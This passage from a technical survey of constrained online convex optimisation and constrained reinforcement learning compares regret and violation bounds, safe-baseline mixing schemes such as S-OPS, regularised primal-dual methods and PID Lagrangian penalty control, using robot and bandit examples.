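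This bound holds only in two dimensions. In the same paper, Balasundaram and colleagues conjectured that the violation is in fact constant, at least in the plane. Their next paper refutes this. *Lower Bound on the Cumulative Constraint Violation for the OGD+Projection algorithm* (Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze, 2026) constructs problems in $d \ge 2$ dimensions on which the algorithm's violation is at least of order

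$$T^{(d-1)/(2d)}.$$

The exponent of $T$ is $1/4$ in the plane, $1/3$ in three dimensions, and approaches $1/2$ as the dimension grows. The adversary starts with a ball and cuts thin caps off it, layer by layer. Between cuts, the adversary uses the losses to draw the learner to the place it will cut next. In the plane, it makes on the order of $T^{3/4}$ cuts, and each adds a penalty of order $T^{-1/2}$ for the learner.

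The construction applies only to this algorithm, whose violation is at most of order $\sqrt T$ in any dimension. Balasundaram and colleagues credit this upper bound to a 2026 paper by Sarkar and Sinha. The strongest lower bound they had previously listed for learners in general is regret of order $\sqrt T$ together with violation of order $\sqrt d$. This lower bound leaves open whether, in a fixed dimension, another algorithm could combine $\sqrt T$ regret with constant violation.

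A learner can also accept more regret to reduce constraint violation. Sinha and Vaze (2025) obtain regret of order $\sqrt{dT} + T^\beta$ and violation of order $dT^{1-\beta}$, up to logarithmic factors, for any chosen $\beta$ between 0 and 1. But their method needs on the order of $T^d$ computation per round, which is $10^8$ when $T = 10{,}000$ and $d = 2$.

### Random constraints without a Slater margin

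A comparator that must be feasible in every round is a poor benchmark when the constraints are merely random. Suppose the robot's constraint in each crossing depends on whether the stairs would make it fall, which happens one time in ten. If the robot takes the stairs with probability $x$, its excess over the budget is $x - 0.05$ in crossings where they would make it fall, and $-0.05$ otherwise. A comparator feasible in every crossing can take the stairs with probability at most 0.05, and averages 4.9 minutes per crossing. A comparator feasible in expectation can take them half the time and averages 4. An algorithm with low regret against the first comparator may still average 0.9 minutes more than the second.

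*Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition* (Yu, Lee and Lee, 2026) uses the stronger comparator. It assumes that the constraints are independent draws from one distribution and that the adversary chooses the losses independently of those draws. Its algorithm has expected regret of order $\sqrt T$ and expected signed violation of order $\sqrt T\log T$, without needing $T$ in advance. An earlier method by Yu, Neely and Wei (2017) needed a Slater margin $\varepsilon$ and had a violation bound of order $\sqrt T/\varepsilon$.

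A margin normally keeps the running total of violations from growing, because the learner can always retreat to a safe choice that lowers it. Yu and colleagues instead subtract a small correction $R_t$ from the total in every round:

$$Q_{t+1} = Q_t + g_t(x_t) - R_t.$$

Each round's correction is chosen so that, when multiplied by the current penalty weight, it covers that round's increase in the surrogate regret bound. The signed violation then equals the final $Q$ plus the sum of the corrections, so the corrections must also stay small. A slightly modified version handles adversarial constraints, with positive violation of order $\sqrt T$ up to logarithmic factors, but again only against a comparator that is feasible in every round.

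| Method | Comparator feasible | Regret | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | In every round | $\sqrt T$ | $T^{3/4}$, positive |
| Surrogate loss | In every round | $\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt T\log T$, positive |
| Gradient step and projection, $d = 2$ | In every round | $\sqrt T$ | $T^{1/3}$, positive |
| Yu and colleagues, random constraints | In expectation | $\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt T\log T$, signed |

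### Comparators between the two extremes

*Cautious regret minimization* (Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues, 2019) requires the comparator to meet its budget over every window of $K$ rounds, so for $K > 1$ it may exceed the budget in some rounds if it compensates within the window. With $K = 1$ it must be feasible in every round, and with $K = T$ it is the comparator of the impossibility result. According to Braverman and colleagues, the 2019 paper's algorithm can achieve regret and violation both of order $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, which is sublinear in $T$ whenever $K$ is.

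Braverman and colleagues study a single budget, where play stops when the budget runs out. They measure how unevenly a comparator spends by how much money would have to move, and over how many rounds, to make its spending even. If this quantity is at most $M$ and no action earns more than a fixed multiple of its cost, the regret is of order $\sqrt{T\log F} + \sqrt M$, where $F$ is the number of comparators.

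In the example with the budget of $T/2$, the strategy that spends everything in the first half caused the problem. It has $M = T^2/8$, so $\sqrt{M}$ is proportional to $T$ and the bound gives no useful guarantee against it.

### A fraction of the optimum

The other way around the impossibility is to keep a strong comparator but require the learner to earn only a fraction of the comparator's reward. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, no action exceeds the budget by more than 1, and some safe strategy stays at least $\rho$ under budget in every round. Here $\rho$ is a Slater margin that must hold through all the adversary's changes.

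Play the optimal strategy with probability $\rho/(1+\rho)$ and the safe one with probability $1/(1+\rho)$. The expected excess in any round is at most

$$\frac{\rho}{1+\rho}\cdot 1 - \frac{1}{1+\rho}\cdot\rho = 0.$$

The mixture is therefore feasible in every round and earns at least a fraction $\rho/(1+\rho)$ of the optimal reward. A learner with low regret against comparators that are feasible in every round also gets that fraction. This holds even if the "optimal" strategy ignores the constraint completely. The fraction is $1/2$ for $\rho = 1$, $1/3$ for $\rho = 0.5$ and $1/11$ for $\rho = 0.1$.

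Bernasconi, Castiglioni and Celli (2024), in *No-Regret is not enough! Bandits with General Constraints through Adaptive Regret Minimization*, prove that no algorithm with sublinear violation can guarantee more than a fraction $\rho/(1+\rho)$ of the unconstrained optimum. This limit applies even in a game that never changes. Suppose that in each round "fast" earns 1 and exceeds the budget by 1, while "slow" earns nothing and saves $\rho$. A learner who must balance its budget can play "fast" in at most a fraction $\rho/(1+\rho)$ of the rounds, while the unconstrained comparator plays it in every round.

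Part of the lost reward is therefore due to the benchmark, not the adversary. But the learner also cannot match a comparator that meets the constraint on average. If "slow" saves $\rho$ per round in the two-phase game, a learner that must keep its violation sublinear in version B can play "fast" at most $\rho T/(1+\rho)$ times in the first half. In version A, that learner then earns at most a fraction $2\rho/(1+\rho)$ of the comparator's reward, or 18 percent for $\rho = 0.1$.

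### Low regret on every interval

When the constraints change, a policy player and a multiplier player competing as in the last section can both have no regret while the violation is still linear, so their competition alone does not guarantee the fraction. Bernasconi and colleagues give an example with three actions and three phases. The safe action always earns nothing and stays under the budget by $\rho$. The other two actions use exactly the budget in the first two phases, and one earns 1 only in the first phase while the other earns 1 only in the second. In the last phase, both of these actions earn nothing and exceed the budget by 1.

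In an example with 9,000 rounds, $\rho = 0.5$ and a penalty capped at 2, a learner who picks the right action in each of the first two phases earns 6,000, twice as much as any fixed action. Suppose that the penalty is 2 throughout the last phase, and the learner plays a costly action 2,000 times and the safe one 1,000 times. Its payoff, including penalties, is $6{,}000 - 4{,}000 + 1{,}000 = 3{,}000$. Always playing the safe action would also have given 3,000, so the learner has zero regret. The multiplier player also has zero regret, because no fixed penalty up to the cap would have collected more. Yet the total cost exceeds the budget by 1,500.

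The learner's early success offsets its later violations. To prevent this, Bernasconi and colleagues require both players to have sublinear regret on every interval of rounds, not just over the whole game. The learner above has a regret of 6,000 in the last phase alone. Under the stronger requirement, a high penalty soon leads the policy player to choose safe actions, which lower the penalty again. The penalty therefore stays bounded even if nobody knows $\rho$, which is needed to set a suitable cap.

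Online gradient descent with a constant step has regret at most $DG\sqrt T$ on every interval within the $T$ rounds, because its proof can start at any round. Ordinary multiplicative weights can fail to keep regret low on every interval, because an action's probability may have become tiny by the time it becomes the best one.

The same algorithm handles random and adversarial constraints without taking the constraint type as input. Under random constraints, both its signed violation and its regret against the best randomized strategy that is feasible in expectation are of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors. Under adversarial constraints, it achieves a fraction $\rho/(1+\rho)$ of the unconstrained optimum with sublinear signed violation.

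This leaves a large gap between the two cases, since a few altered constraints are enough to lose the full guarantee. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues, 2026) narrows this gap for learners who choose among a finite set of actions. It defines $C$ as the distance between the expected constraints and the nearest fixed constraint, summed over all rounds and actions. If the learner sees the losses and costs of all actions after each round, regret and positive violation are both of order $\sqrt T + C$, up to logarithms. Here the comparator only has to be feasible on average.

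If the adversary changes one action's cost by 2 in each of 100 rounds out of 10,000, $C$ is at most 200 and the bound is useful. In version A of the two-phase game, $C = T$ and the bound is trivial, as the impossibility result requires. When the learner sees only the costs of the actions it plays, the regret bound rises to order $\sqrt T + C\sqrt T$, which is trivial even in the example with 100 altered rounds.

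### Adversarial constraints in decision processes

In a CMDP, mixing occupancy measures gives a fraction of the optimum in the same way, but an episode of $L$ steps can exceed its budget by up to $L$. If a safe policy has a total margin of $\rho$ per episode, the balance comes out at

$$\frac{\rho}{L+\rho}.$$

*A Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Long-Term Constraints* (Germano, Stradi and colleagues, 2024) gave the first algorithm for CMDPs whose constraints an adversary may choose freely. The policy player runs a method for adversarial MDPs with unknown transitions that has low regret on every interval of episodes. The multiplier player runs online gradient descent on penalties between 0 and $T^{1/4}$. This cap rises slowly with $T$ because the algorithm isn't given $\rho$. The learner earns the fraction above of the reward of the best policy that is feasible on average,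 and its signed violation is sublinear.

If the constraints are random instead, regret and signed violation are both of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithms, provided that

$$\rho \ge T^{-1/8}L\sqrt{20m}$$

for $m$ constraints. Otherwise the rate is $T^{3/4}$. The condition is very demanding. With ten steps, one constraint and a margin of 1, it holds only after 16 trillion episodes. Even with the largest possible margin, 10, it takes 160,000.

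Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints*, drop Slater's condition and assume the learner sees only the rewards and costs on its own path. For random constraints, their algorithm has regret and positive violation of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, even if no policy satisfies the constraints with any margin. For adversarial constraints, the signed violation has the same rate, again without requiring a margin.

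Their algorithm estimates the cost of each state-action pair and runs mirror descent, without a multiplier, on the occupancy measures that seem to satisfy the constraints. While random noise could explain the total violation, the algorithm weights all past observations equally. Once the violation exceeds that level, it gives recent observations more weight so that the estimates can follow an adversary who changes the costs.

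Under adversarial constraints, the learner also earns a fraction $\rho/(1+\rho)$ of the unconstrained optimum, but $\rho$ is now the safe policy's smallest margin at any state-action pair it visits. If a safe policy has a margin of 0.1 at each of ten steps, the fraction is one eleventh, which matches Germano and colleagues' formula for a total margin of 1. If the policy instead has a margin of 1 at one step and none at the other nine, its $\rho$ is zero, and the policy no longer supports any guarantee on reward.

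## Average violation, single policies and safety in every episode

The bounds in the last two sections limit either the signed violation or the positive violation, which counts only the excess over budget. Someone who deploys a trained policy will probably also want to know whether the final policy stays within budget and whether the machine stayed within budget in every episode of training.

### Four guarantees

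The game with the actions "fast" and "slow" is enough to distinguish these guarantees. "Fast" has a cost of 1, "slow" has a cost of 0, and the budget is 0.5, so a policy that chooses each action with probability 0.5 has an expected cost equal to the budget. The table gives the results of four possible training runs of 10,000 rounds.

| Policy in each round | Signed violation | Positive violation | Last policy within budget | Every policy within budget |
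|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Fast" in odd rounds, "slow" in even ones | 0 | 2,500 | yes | no |
| "Fast" if the round number is a perfect square, otherwise the coin toss | 50 | 50 | no | no |
| "Fast" until the last round, then the coin toss | 4,999.5 | 4,999.5 | yes | no |
| The coin toss throughout | 0 | 0 | yes | yes |

If every policy is within budget, the other three guarantees follow. A small positive violation implies a small signed violation, because dropping the negative terms can only raise the sum. The first three runs show that no other implication holds in general.

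A bound on the total positive violation limits how many rounds can be bad, but a bound on the signed violation does not. If the total positive violation is $V$, at most $V/\varepsilon$ rounds exceed the budget by $\varepsilon$ or more. In the run with perfect squares, $V = 50$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$ give a limit of 100 rounds, which equals the number of "fast" rounds.

Researchers also use the term "last-iterate convergence" for a stronger property, in which the violation and the shortfall in reward both tend to zero as the round number grows. The average positive violation then tends to zero too. A theorem about the one policy an algorithm returns after a fixed number of rounds guarantees much less about the earlier policies.

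### What a mixture policy guarantees

In the earlier run where online gradient descent set the penalty, the signed violation averaged 0.0025 a round, although each of the 5,025 "fast" rounds exceeded the budget by 0.5. The positive violation therefore totaled 2,512.5, or about 0.25 a round. A longer run with smaller steps brings the signed average closer to zero but leaves the positive average at 0.25.

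The last policy in that run was "slow", which stays within the budget but earns nothing. The policy one round earlier was "fast", which uses twice the budget. The algorithm never played the best policy, the coin toss, in any round.

The regret theorem covers only the mixture of all 10,000 policies, whose expected cost of 0.5025 is an average over both the random draw of a policy and what happens in the episode. An operator who draws a new policy before each episode gets that average, but one who draws once and keeps the result has a 50.25 percent chance of running "fast" indefinitely. If a company drew a policy separately for each of 1,000 robots, about half of them would always exceed the budget.

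Lu and colleagues consider this undesirable for safety-critical applications, since any single policy in the mixture may violate the constraints badly. The mixture also takes more memory to store than a single policy. With 100 states and 10 actions, one policy is a table of 1,000 probabilities, while the mixture needs 10 million.

### Regularising both players

The oscillation arises because the best response switches between "fast" and "slow" whenever the penalty crosses 1. Reducing the step size makes the penalty oscillate less, but the policy still switches completely from one to the other.

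Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, remove the jump by adding a term for each player to the Lagrangian:

$$L_\tau(\pi,\lambda) = r(\pi) - \lambda\big(d(\pi) - \alpha\big) + \tau\Big(\mathcal{H}(\pi) + \tfrac12\lambda^2\Big).$$

The entropy $\mathcal{H}(\pi)$ is largest when the policy chooses all actions equally often, so the policy player, who maximizes, now has a reason to randomize. The multiplier player minimizes, so the squared term discourages a high penalty. The parameter $\tau$ controls the strength of both effects.

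In the game, let $p$ be the probability of "fast". The best response to a penalty $\lambda$ is now

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(\lambda - 1)/\tau}},$$

which changes smoothly. With $\tau = 0.01$, a penalty of 0.98 gives "fast" a probability of 88 percent, 1.00 gives 50 percent and 1.02 gives 12 percent. A single penalty can therefore pick out a randomized policy, which was impossible without the entropy term.

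Müller and colleagues don't compute a best response. Their policy player makes one multiplicative update in each round, and the multiplier player takes a gradient step that also shrinks the old penalty:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \Pi_{[0,\Lambda]}\big((1-\eta\tau)\lambda_t + \eta\,(d(\pi_t) - \alpha)\big).$$

Suppose first that $\tau = 0$, the cap $\Lambda$ is 2, and the learner starts with a penalty of 0 and a 50 percent probability of choosing "fast". With small steps, this probability swings between about 10 and 90 percent throughout training, the same circling as in matching pennies.

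Regularisation acts like friction. If we measure the distance from the resting point by the error in the penalty and half the error in the log-odds of "fast", then close to that point each round multiplies the squared distance by about

$$(1 - \eta\tau)^2 + \frac{\eta^2}{4}.$$

Without regularisation this factor is above 1, so the swings grow. With $\eta = \tau = 0.01$ it is 0.999825, and the swings shrink to about 42 percent of their previous size every 10,000 rounds.

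The final policy slightly exceeds the budget, however. The multiplier stops changing when the excess cost equals $\tau\lambda$, about 0.01 here, so the final policy plays "fast" 51 percent of the time. A working budget of 0.49 would correct this exactly, but choosing it requires knowing the optimal penalty. A smaller $\tau$ reduces the error but also weakens the damping, so the learner needs smaller steps and more rounds.

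For general CMDPs, this trade-off makes the proven rate very slow. Müller and colleagues show that when the learner can evaluate policies exactly, every policy after on the order of $\varepsilon^{-10}$ updates is within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward and of each budget. Halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies the number of updates by 1,024. The rate is slow partly because the theorem covers any number of constraints, and to control each one separately, the proof lets the cap on the penalties grow like $1/\varepsilon$.

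If the transitions and rewards are unknown, the algorithm uses optimistic estimates of them, including an optimistic estimate of future entropy. After $K$ episodes, the positive violation and the total shortfall in reward, counted without cancellation, are both of order $K^{0.93}$. This was the first such result for an algorithm that updates policy and penalty together, and it answers a question that Efroni and colleagues had left open. The bound is not very encouraging for practice. Ignoring constants, the bound on the average violation is still 0.38 after a million episodes, and reaching 0.1 takes more than 100 trillion.

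The algorithm does better in simulations. Müller and colleagues tested it on a randomly generated CMDP with five states, five actions and five steps per episode. They deliberately made the reward and the constraint conflict, because otherwise a good policy tends to satisfy the constraint and nothing oscillates. The unregularised algorithm kept violating the constraint until the end of the run, while the regularised one's violations died down. As in the small game, changing the learning rate altered the speed of the unregularised algorithm's oscillations but not their size.

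The unregularised algorithm scored better on signed regret, so a researcher who reported only that measure would have recommended the less safe method. In these experiments, the regularised algorithm used a tuned step size and $\tau$. With the theorem's values, it would have needed many more episodes to show a benefit.

### A penalty that grows with the excess

A year earlier, Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, had obtained a much better rate under stronger assumptions. They use the augmented Lagrangian, in which the charge for each further unit of cost rises with the excess. With one constraint, the policy player maximizes

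$$r(\pi) - \frac{1}{2\eta}\Big(\max\big\{0,\ \lambda_t + \eta\,(d(\pi) - \alpha)\big\}\Big)^2,$$

and the expression inside the large brackets becomes the next penalty.

In the game with $\eta = 10$ and an initial penalty of 0, the policy player gains by playing "fast" more often until the marginal charge, $10(p - 0.5)$, reaches 1. It therefore chooses $p = 0.6$, and the next penalty is 1. At that penalty the best choice is the optimal policy, $p = 0.5$, which leaves the penalty unchanged, so the learner plays it from the second round on. Its total positive violation is 0.1, compared with 2,512.5 for the ordinary Lagrangian.

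In an unknown CMDP, estimation errors prevent such fast convergence, but the positive violation and the total shortfall in reward are both of order $\sqrt K$. Efroni and colleagues' linear programs already achieved that rate, but the 2023 method uses dynamic programming instead of solving a linear program in every episode.

Two requirements limit its use. The learner must start with a policy that it knows to be strictly safe and a lower bound on that policy's margin. It plays this policy in a first phase, whose length grows like the inverse square of the margin, until its model is accurate enough. The policy player's problem is also no longer an ordinary MDP, because the squared term makes its payoff non-linear in the occupancy measure. Müller and colleagues solve it with a Frank–Wolfe method that requires solving a sequence of MDPs. With the step sizes and accuracies in their analysis, the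 bound on the length of this sequence grows like $k^5$ in the $k$-th episode after the first phase, which is a factor of $10^{10}$ by the hundredth such episode.

The 2024 algorithm has neither requirement. In each episode, it evaluates its current policy once for each reward or cost function, and it needs no safe policy to start from, but its exponent is 0.93 instead of 0.5.

### One policy at the end of training

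Lu and colleagues want a single, deployable randomized policy. They also regularize both players, but focus on the penalty. If the entropy term makes the best response to each penalty unique, it is enough to find a good penalty and then compute the best response to it.

Each iteration of their algorithm makes one natural policy gradient update on the regularised reward, followed by one gradient step on the penalties. At the end, the algorithm holds the final penalties fixed, makes a few more policy updates, and returns the resulting policy.

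Lu and colleagues demonstrate their method on a two-armed bandit problem. The first arm earns a reward of 1. The second earns no reward but counts 1 towards a requirement that must average at least 0.7, so the best policy pulls the first arm 30 percent of the time. Over 1,000 iterations, the policies of the earlier primal-dual method by Ding and colleagues kept oscillating. Lu and colleagues used 950 joint updates followed by 50 policy updates, and report that their method converges to zero violation and zero shortfall.

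That is very nearly right. With their regularisation weights of 0.01, the policy at the resting point pulls the first arm about 31 percent of the time, so it misses the requirement by about 0.01. During training, though, the violation is much larger. If the penalty starts at 0, as in their theorems, it takes about 140 iterations to reach 1, and until then the policy almost always pulls the first arm. By then the positive violations add up to about 100.

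By the theorem, with one policy update per penalty update, the algorithm needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-3.5}$ policy-gradient evaluations, up to logarithmic factors, before both the shortfall and the violation are of order $\varepsilon$. The table ignores constants, and the 2024 result is for fixed-length episodes instead of discounted rewards, so only the rough scale is comparable.

| Method | Evaluations | $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | $\varepsilon = 0.01$ |
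|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues (2024) | $\varepsilon^{-10}$ | $10^{10}$ | $10^{20}$ |
| Lu and colleagues, one update, any starting policy | $\varepsilon^{-5}$ | 100,000 | $10^{10}$ |
| Lu and colleagues, one update, good starting policy | $\varepsilon^{-3.5}$ | 3,162 | $10^7$ |
| Lu and colleagues, two updates, good starting policy | $\varepsilon^{-2.75}$ | 562 | 316,228 |
| Lu and colleagues, nearly exact best response | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | 100 | 10,000 |

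A good starting policy helps because the penalty and the best response change only a little in each iteration, so a policy that is already close to the best response can stay close with a single update. Near the best response, each update roughly squares the remaining error, so a second update reduces it much further. The algorithm can find such a starting policy with extra updates at the initial penalty, and their number grows only like $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$.

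The rate of $\varepsilon^{-3.5}$ assumes exact policy evaluations, a finite number of states and actions, and Slater's condition. The user needs the margin in Slater's condition to cap the penalties. Unlike many earlier last-iterate results, this one doesn't require the starting states to cover the whole state space. Lu and colleagues extend it to policies built from linear features, if the features represent the value functions with an error of order at most $\varepsilon^4$, which is about 0.0001 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

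They also compared the algorithm with five other last-iterate methods on two small grid problems, one with a cliff (21 states) and one with landmines (25 states). The algorithm converged fastest and did not oscillate. But even in theory, the final policy may exceed its budget by an amount of order $\varepsilon$, so a user who needs strict compliance has to train with a smaller budget.

### Starting from a policy known to be safe

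A learner that knows nothing about the costs can't stay within a budget from the first episode because, as Müller and colleagues point out, it can't tell that an action is unsafe before trying it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* (2023) accepts some violation for the same reason. It imposes a limit at every step of an episode, which is stricter than a budget for the expected total cost.

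A learner can't always ensure safety by using only policies whose highest plausible cost is within budget. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) notes that early in training there may be no such policy. For example, a robot with no data can't rule out a fall, whichever route it takes.

The usual remedy is to give the learner a baseline policy that is known to be strictly safe. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) shows that a learner with such a baseline can achieve zero violation with arbitrarily high probability and regret of order $\sqrt K$. If the learner knows only that a strictly safe policy exists, the paper gives a weaker guarantee that the violation stays bounded as $K$ grows.

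*Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024) extended this to adversarial losses, with costs drawn from a fixed distribution. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) improved the regret bound of the earlier paper's algorithm, Safe Optimistic Policy Search (S-OPS). The learner knows a baseline policy and an upper bound $\beta < \alpha$ on its expected cost, where $\alpha$ is the budget. The baseline's margin is $d = \alpha - \beta$, or the smallest such margin when there are several constraints.

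In each episode, S-OPS uses mirror descent to choose a candidate among the policies whose lowest plausible cost is within budget. This optimistic choice keeps good policies available while data is scarce, but the candidate may be unsafe. S-OPS therefore also computes the candidate's highest plausible cost $w$. If $w$ exceeds the budget, it plays the baseline with probability

$$\lambda = \frac{w - \alpha}{w - \beta}$$

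and the candidate otherwise. (Here $\lambda$ is a probability, not a penalty.) This choice makes $\lambda\beta + (1-\lambda)w$ exactly equal to $\alpha$. As long as $\beta$ and $w$ are valid upper bounds, the expected cost of the episode is within budget.

For the robot, the budget is 0.05 falls per crossing, and the ramp is a baseline with no falls. Suppose that the candidate is the stairs and that the data so far allow up to 0.2 falls per crossing. The robot then takes the ramp with probability

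$$\lambda = \frac{0.2 - 0.05}{0.2 - 0} = 0.75,$$

and the stairs with probability 0.25. The stairs actually cause 0.1 falls on average, so it expects 0.025 falls, half of what the budget allows. Its average time is 4.5 minutes, half a minute more than the best policy within the budget.

A baseline with a smaller margin makes exploration much slower. The last column of the table uses a baseline that takes the stairs 40 percent of the time, with 0.04 expected falls.

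| Highest plausible falls on the stairs | Chance of the candidate, margin 0.05 | Chance of the candidate, margin 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 25% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 17% |

As the robot collects data, even the lowest plausible number of falls on the stairs comes to exceed the budget, so always taking the stairs is no longer a candidate. The candidate policy then approaches a fair coin toss between stairs and ramp, and the robot needs the baseline less and less.

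S-OPS meets the budget in every episode only if we count the coin toss that picks the candidate as part of the policy. After the toss, S-OPS follows the chosen candidate for the whole episode, and that candidate's own expected cost may be over budget. The run that alternated between "fast" and "slow" broke the budget in half its rounds. A learner that tosses a fair coin before each round plays "fast" about as often but meets the budget in every round, because its expected cost is averaged over the toss. Since the guarantee concerns expected cost, the robot can still fall when the policy is within budget.

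The guarantee holds with high probability over the whole training run. If the user sets the failure probability to 5 percent, all the confidence bounds hold at once in at least 95 percent of runs. If any bound fails, the theorem gives no guarantee for any episode in that run.

Safety also depends on the bound for the baseline being correct. Suppose its designers believe the baseline causes 0.04 falls per crossing, but a worn floor has raised the true number to 0.06. With $w = 0.2$, the robot plays the baseline in about 94 percent of crossings, and the expected number of falls per crossing is 0.0625. This exceeds the budget even though the robot follows the rule exactly.

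### The cost of staying safe

Rearranging the mixing rule shows how much reward the learner loses by playing the baseline:

$$\lambda\,d \le (1-\lambda)(w - \alpha).$$

The left side is the chance of playing the baseline times its margin, and the right side is the candidate's possible excess times the chance of playing the candidate. This last factor matters in the proof because the learner gathers information about the candidate only when playing it. Zuo and Stradi show that the right side, summed over $T$ episodes, is of order $\sqrt T$. Dividing by $d$ gives regret of order $\sqrt T/d$. The earlier analysis did not use this factor and gave $\sqrt T/d^2$ for margins below 1.

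A poor baseline still makes this bound large, even if much safer policies exist. The Slater margin $\rho$ is the largest margin of any policy. Zuo and Stradi's second algorithm, Margin-Adaptive Optimistic Policy Search (MA-OPS), first looks for a better baseline. It computes the highest plausible value of $\rho$ and selects the policy that would attain it. It then computes the lowest plausible margin of that policy. The search ends when this margin, or the original baseline's margin, is at least half the highest plausible value of $\rho$.

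Throughout the search, MA-OPS mixes its candidates with the original baseline, so the budget still holds in every episode. It then runs S-OPS with the new baseline, whose margin is at least $\rho/2$. Up to logarithms and the size of the problem, the regret is of order

$$\frac{\sqrt T}{\rho} + \frac{1}{d\rho}.$$

The original margin now affects only the search term, which doesn't grow with $T$. For $d = 0.01$, $\rho = 0.1$ and a million episodes, this expression is 11,000, compared with 100,000 for $\sqrt T/d$.

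With 10 steps, 100 states and 10 actions, the omitted factors multiply the first term by about 32,000 and the second by a billion, so the bound is trivial for roughly the first 100 billion episodes. During that period the learner has no useful guarantee on how much reward it gives up, although the budget still holds from the first episode.

No algorithm that is safe in every episode can improve the dependence on $T$, $d$ and $\rho$ by more than logarithmic factors. Zuo and Stradi prove this using problems with one step and three actions. The term $1/(d\rho)$ comes from a pair of problems in which two actions have low loss, but only one is safe, with margin $\rho$. The learner doesn't know which one, so to be safe in both problems it can give these two actions a total probability of only about $d/\rho$, and must play the baseline otherwise.

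Each time the learner tries one of the two, it gains information proportional to $\rho^2$. The information per episode is therefore proportional to $d\rho$, so any learner needs on the order of $1/(d\rho)$ episodes to tell the two problems apart, and it loses a constant amount of reward in almost all of them. With $d = 0.01$ and $\rho = 0.1$, that is on the order of 1,000 episodes.

The term $\sqrt T/\rho$ arises when an action's cost is either exactly on budget or about $1/\sqrt T$ above it. After $T$ episodes the learner can't reliably distinguish the two cases. To be safe in both, it has to play a worse action with probability about $1/(\rho\sqrt T)$ in every episode, which adds up to $\sqrt T/\rho$.

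Without a safe baseline, the learner has to exceed the budget while it finds one. A variant of S-OPS called CV-OPS does this with a total positive violation of order $1/\rho^4$, however long training lasts. For $\rho = 0.1$, that is 10,000 units before constants and logarithms.

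## Neural-network policies trained with a learned penalty

When the policy is a neural network, online gradient descent on the learned penalty, the Lagrange multiplier, keeps its regret bound because the Lagrangian is linear in the multiplier for any policy. The policy updates have no such guarantee, because the Lagrangian generally isn't concave in the network's weights. The proof therefore has to include the policy's error as an unknown term.

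### The bound with error terms

Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the amount by which the policy in round $t$ falls short of a best response to the current penalty:

$$\varepsilon_t = D(\lambda_t) - L(\pi_t,\lambda_t).$$

The dual function $D$ takes its maximum over all policies, so $\varepsilon_t$ covers both imperfect training and the limits of what the network can represent.

The multiplier player also has to estimate the excess cost $g_t$ from a limited number of episodes. Suppose that the mean of its estimate, given the current policy and everything before it, is within $b$ of $g_t$. Adding both errors to the earlier derivation gives

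$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\big(r^*-r(\pi_t)\big)\right] \le \frac{R}{T} + \bar\varepsilon + \Lambda b, \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T g_t\right] \le \frac{R/T + \bar\varepsilon + \Lambda b}{\Lambda-\lambda^*},$$

where $\bar\varepsilon$ is the average expected policy error.

If the estimates are unbiased, $b = 0$ and noise affects only $R$. Estimates from fresh episodes of the current policy are unbiased, but estimates from old data or a learned cost model may not be. Using actual falls made the robot's bounds 19 times larger because that factor came from the largest possible single observation. In expectation, only the mean square of the estimate matters, so $R$ is about 6 times larger than with exact costs. Averaging 100 crossings before each update reduces that increase to 17 percent, but each update then takes 100 times as many crossings.

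Longer training reduces $R/T$ but not necessarily the other two terms. In the game with "fast" and "slow" and a cap of 2, if $\bar\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $b = 0.01$, the bound on the average violation is 0.08 after 10,000 rounds and still 0.071 after a million.

In an extreme case, the network might get stuck and always play "fast". The penalty then climbs to its cap within 100 rounds and stays there. The multiplier's regret after 10,000 rounds is 50.5, well within its bound of 100, yet every round exceeds the budget by 0.5. Low regret for the multiplier is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the policy responds to the penalty.

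These bounds apply to averages over training, and guarantees for the last policy require a much smaller approximation error. For policies built from linear features and a target error of 0.1, Lu and colleagues allow an approximation error of order $10^{-4}$, while two earlier theorems that they list allow only $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-16}$. None of these three theorems covers neural networks.

### Oscillation and feedback control

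*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) treats the learned penalty as a control engineering problem. Online gradient descent on the multiplier is a form of integral control, because the penalty follows the accumulated excess of cost over the limit. The penalty therefore keeps rising until the cost has fallen back to the limit, and the two oscillate like the players' strategies in matching pennies.

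Their remedy adds a proportional term, which reacts to the current excess, and a derivative term, which reacts to a rising cost:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big\{0,\ K_P\, g_k + K_I I_k + K_D \max\{0,\ d_k - d_{k-1}\}\big\}, \qquad I_k = \max\{0,\ I_{k-1} + g_k\}.$$

Here $d_k$ is the cost of the $k$-th policy. With $K_P = K_D = 0$, the rule is online gradient descent with step size $K_I$ and no cap. The full rule is a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller.

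Stooke and colleagues tested the rule in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots must reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards. The robots range from a simple point to a four-legged machine with 12 joints. They trained neural-network policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy.

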